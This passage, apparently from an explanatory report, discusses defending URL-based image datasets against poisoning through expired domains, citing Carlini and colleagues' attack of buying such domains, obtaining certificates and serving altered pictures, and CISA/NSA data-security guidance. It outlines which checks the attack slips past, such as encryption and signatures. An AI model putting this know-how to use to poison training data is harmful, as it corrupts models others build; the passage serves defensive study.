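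A download tool could combine the two checks by accepting every picture whose hash matches, and accepting a changed picture only if the domain's registration is older than the dataset. This would keep most harmless edits and usually reject changed pictures from expired domains that someone else has bought. Carlini and colleagues didn't test this combination, and it would be weaker than a strict hash check because it would miss domains sold at auction before deletion.

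Some domains have no published date, including those under Germany's .de. Rejecting every undated domain would exclude changed pictures hosted on much of the German web, while accepting all undated domains would leave them as exposed as before. The hash check is most valuable for these domains because it doesn't depend on registration records.

The rule is less suitable for new web crawls. Many new registrations are for expired names, and many of the buyers presumably build ordinary websites, so rejecting all such names would exclude much legitimate new material. A new page also has no original copy to compare it with. For new crawls, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then need to control many sites, but this requirement would also remove any pair that only one site publishes.

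### Official guidance

Government advice on AI data now covers the risk from expired domains. In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced a joint information sheet with the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the sheet, but the advice is not mandatory. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary lists expired domains under data supply chain risks, separately from deliberate poisoning, though buying an expired domain and replacing its pictures would fall under both.

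ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* (2025) lists the ten practices the NSA guidance recommends. They include verifying data integrity during storage and transport, using digital signatures to authenticate trusted revisions, encrypting data, and repeating risk assessments.

Some of these practices protect a URL-based dataset less than they seem to. Encryption in transit shows that a picture came from example.com without interference, but not who holds example.com. Carlini and colleagues obtained valid security certificates for every domain they bought, so their server could answer encrypted requests. Similarly, a digital signature on the list proves that the addresses and captions are genuine, but not that the pictures are. If the dataset's makers add image hashes to the list before signing it, one signature protects the addresses, captions and pictures, though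 users still lose every picture that has changed for harmless reasons.
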